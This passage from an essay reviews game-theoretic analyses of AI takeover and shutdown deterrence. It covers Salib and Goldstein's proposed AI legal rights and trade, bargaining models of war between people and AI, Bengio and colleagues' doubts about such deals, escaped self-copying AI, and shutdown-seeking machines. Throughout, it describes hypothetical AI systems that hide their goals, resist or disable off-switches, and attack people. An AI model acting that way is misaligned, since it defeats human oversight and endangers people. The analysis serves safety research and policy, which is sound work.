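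The argument applies beyond the Mars case, because any system that expects the danger of shutdown to pass has a reason to wait. If the 1 per cent risk in Saklakov's example ended after 20 steps, compliance would be worth about 84. But the system would then be complying because it expected its operators to lose the ability to shut it down, which few operators would consider a success for deterrence.

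### Rights that change the payoffs

Law might provide an assurance that operators cannot. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (circulated in 2024 and published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026), Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems roughly as capable as people but with goals that people do not share. In the 2024 version, people and the AI each either attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

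| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and legal punishment does not solve it. The AI already expects people to shut it down if they can, so a threat to shut it down for breaking the law adds no deterrent.

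An obvious remedy is to give the AI a legal right not to be switched off unnecessarily. People would still make the AI work for them, but they would treat it somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get 1,500 and people would get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by going to war, which would get it 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

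They nevertheless reject this right as a safety measure, mainly because the AI would have little reason to believe in it. Everything the right gives the AI comes at people's expense, and people who expect AI systems to grow stronger have a motive to break the promise while they still can. The arrangement also depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack brought people 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would have to hand over more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

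Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a serious breach might leave no court to enforce it. Each small bargain leaves both sides better off. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, although mutual attack remains one too.

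This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein expect would generally only increase the number of trades needed. Their expectation holds only for an extremely patient system. At Saklakov's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 300, so no number of trades would be enough. For the trades to be enough, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.9994, or each trade would have to be worth more than 50 at a factor of 0.99.

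A risk of shutdown has the same effect as discounting. Even a perfectly patient AI would value the series at only 300 if it faced a 1 per cent chance of permanent shutdown after each trade. That chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent for trade to be worth more than 5,000. Patience makes Saklakov's system more willing to fight but Salib and Goldstein's more willing to trade, because only the second can expect to survive long enough to benefit from peace. The right to sue is supposed to protect the AI's survival by making it costly for people to destroy it at will, but it would also restrict the operator's freedom to switch the AI off.

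In return, people could use punishments milder than shutdown. An AI with property can pay a fine, and an AI that earns money can lose a licence to trade, so its operators would not have to choose between ignoring an offence and shutting the system down. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how the AI uses its computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would base penalties on how far an offence moved the AI towards uncontrollable power, since many such offences would do no immediate harm.

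Trade also has to remain worthwhile as AI systems improve. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, even if it could do the work better itself, to free its chips for something more valuable. If it were short of energy instead, it might prefer to do without people, who need energy to live.

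The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the idea plausible, but the people in these studies could not copy themselves or expect to become vastly stronger than their trading partners, as an AI system might.

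Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous. People would then give up profitable control over machines they could still dominate, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise to a machine they already fear. But the rights might be hard to withdraw. In the 2026 version, Salib and Goldstein add that existing law will make the danger worse.

### Bargaining over the off-switch

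Most disputes between enemies end without a war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks whether the same would hold between people and AI systems. He uses a bargaining model associated with Fearon. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the prize by fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4 to a war.

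More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is w and the war destroys a share d, a peaceful deal can give the AI anything between

w(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d).

This range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70 per cent, each demands at least 0.56, and the demands add up to more than there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely here. Test scores show how well an AI answers questions, but nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from. Some people may also refuse to believe that a machine could fight them.

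Disagreement about how well an off-switch works matters just as much. Suppose that operators know their switch would defeat nine rebellions in ten, but the system believes it would defeat only three. At a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the system fights if fighting itself would do it little damage, because it acts on its own estimate. Demonstrating the switch might correct that estimate, but it might also teach the system how to disable the switch.

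Even if both sides agree on their current odds of winning a war, they may not trust each other to keep a deal later. Suppose they are dividing a prize of 1 now and another of 1 later, and the winner of a war now takes the 80 per cent of both that survives. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning now but will have a 90 per cent chance later. By fighting now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the second prize, leaving them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them all of the first prize, they would get only 1.28, so they attack. The AI would promise to take less later, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

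Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power in this way, sometimes in sudden jumps, so he favours limiting how fast their abilities grow. He also recommends better measurement of those abilities, as well as trade and political rights.

A deal about the off-switch is harder still, because the deal itself changes who is stronger. Goldstein compares such deals to disputes over high ground, which gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next fight. A system that accepts a working switch can do little if people then break the rest of the agreement, so it may refuse even generous terms. This applies only to a system that is already able to refuse. People install the switch in a new system without its agreement, which is a good reason to install one before the system is powerful enough to bargain.

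Salib and Goldstein argue that a shutdown switch could deter an AI system from attacking even if it worked only some of the time, and that a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an AI takeover could also deter an attack. How reliable the switch must be depends on how well the system is assured that it won't be shut down if it complies. If a compliant system faces only a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, a switch that stops one rebellion in ten is enough to deter it.

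### When people are the weaker side

All of these bargains rely on the AI having something to fear from a fight or to gain from peace. Bengio and colleagues doubt that those incentives would last. They compare the situation to peace between two nuclear powers, which would have no basis if one could safely destroy the other. A self-preserving AI that was too weak to take over might make a deal with people and keep it, but probably only until it was strong enough to win.

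A system threatened with shutdown would have good reason to hide its goals, so its obedience reveals little about what it would do if the threat disappeared. A navy that saw years of good behaviour might relax its precautions at the wrong time. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that the AI would go on needing people. They think it would be more like an invasive species than a predator that would starve without its prey, because developers design AI systems to do the work that people do now.

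Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails against a sufficiently powerful AI, but they argue that even an AI sure of victory might avoid a war that would destroy resources it wants or end a profitable trade. This is a fair defense of trade, which can give an AI a reason to keep the peace even when it no longer fears losing. It does not apply to the threat of shutdown, which stops deterring an AI once the AI is confident that nobody can carry it out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people should either not build such superintelligent agents or first find a way to make them safe by design.

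*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, doubts that anyone could deter an AI that has already escaped and copied itself, and recommends preparing for one instead. It says governments should watch for such systems, study them on computers with no outside connections, and have teams and equipment ready to respond. It also says they should stop training AI on the methods they use to detect malicious AI, which it compares to handing an enemy their war plans.

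The authorities might still offer such a system safety in return for good behaviour, but that would reward it for escaping and show other systems that they could benefit from escaping too.

### Machines that want to be switched off

The threat of shutdown also cannot deter an AI system that wants to be shut down. Goldstein and the philosopher Pamela Robinson have proposed building systems with shutdown as their final goal. Saklakov leaves such systems out of his model as unnatural exceptions, but they would have no reason to secure their own future by taking over. If one acquired a dangerous ability, it might well use that ability to switch itself off, which would warn its developers before a system with a more ambitious goal acquired the same ability.

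A navy would get a machine that values shutdown to finish a patrol by offering to switch it off afterwards. But the navy would also switch it off if it became dangerous. Suppose that shutdown is worth 100 to the machine, that it discounts each step by 0.99, and that the patrol takes 100 steps. Finishing the patrol is then worth about 37. Causing an alarm that gets it switched off at the next step is worth 99, so the machine prefers to cause one if the chance of success is above about 37 per cent. Soares and colleagues found the same danger in a machine whose reward for shutting down was too high.

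The operator could threaten to keep the machine running if it misbehaved, but could hardly carry out that threat while the machine was shelling ferries. If the vessel's weapons had a separate control, the navy could lock the guns and leave the software on, which would end the danger without rewarding the machine with shutdown. This would not work if the software itself were the danger, for example if the machine were breaking into other computers.
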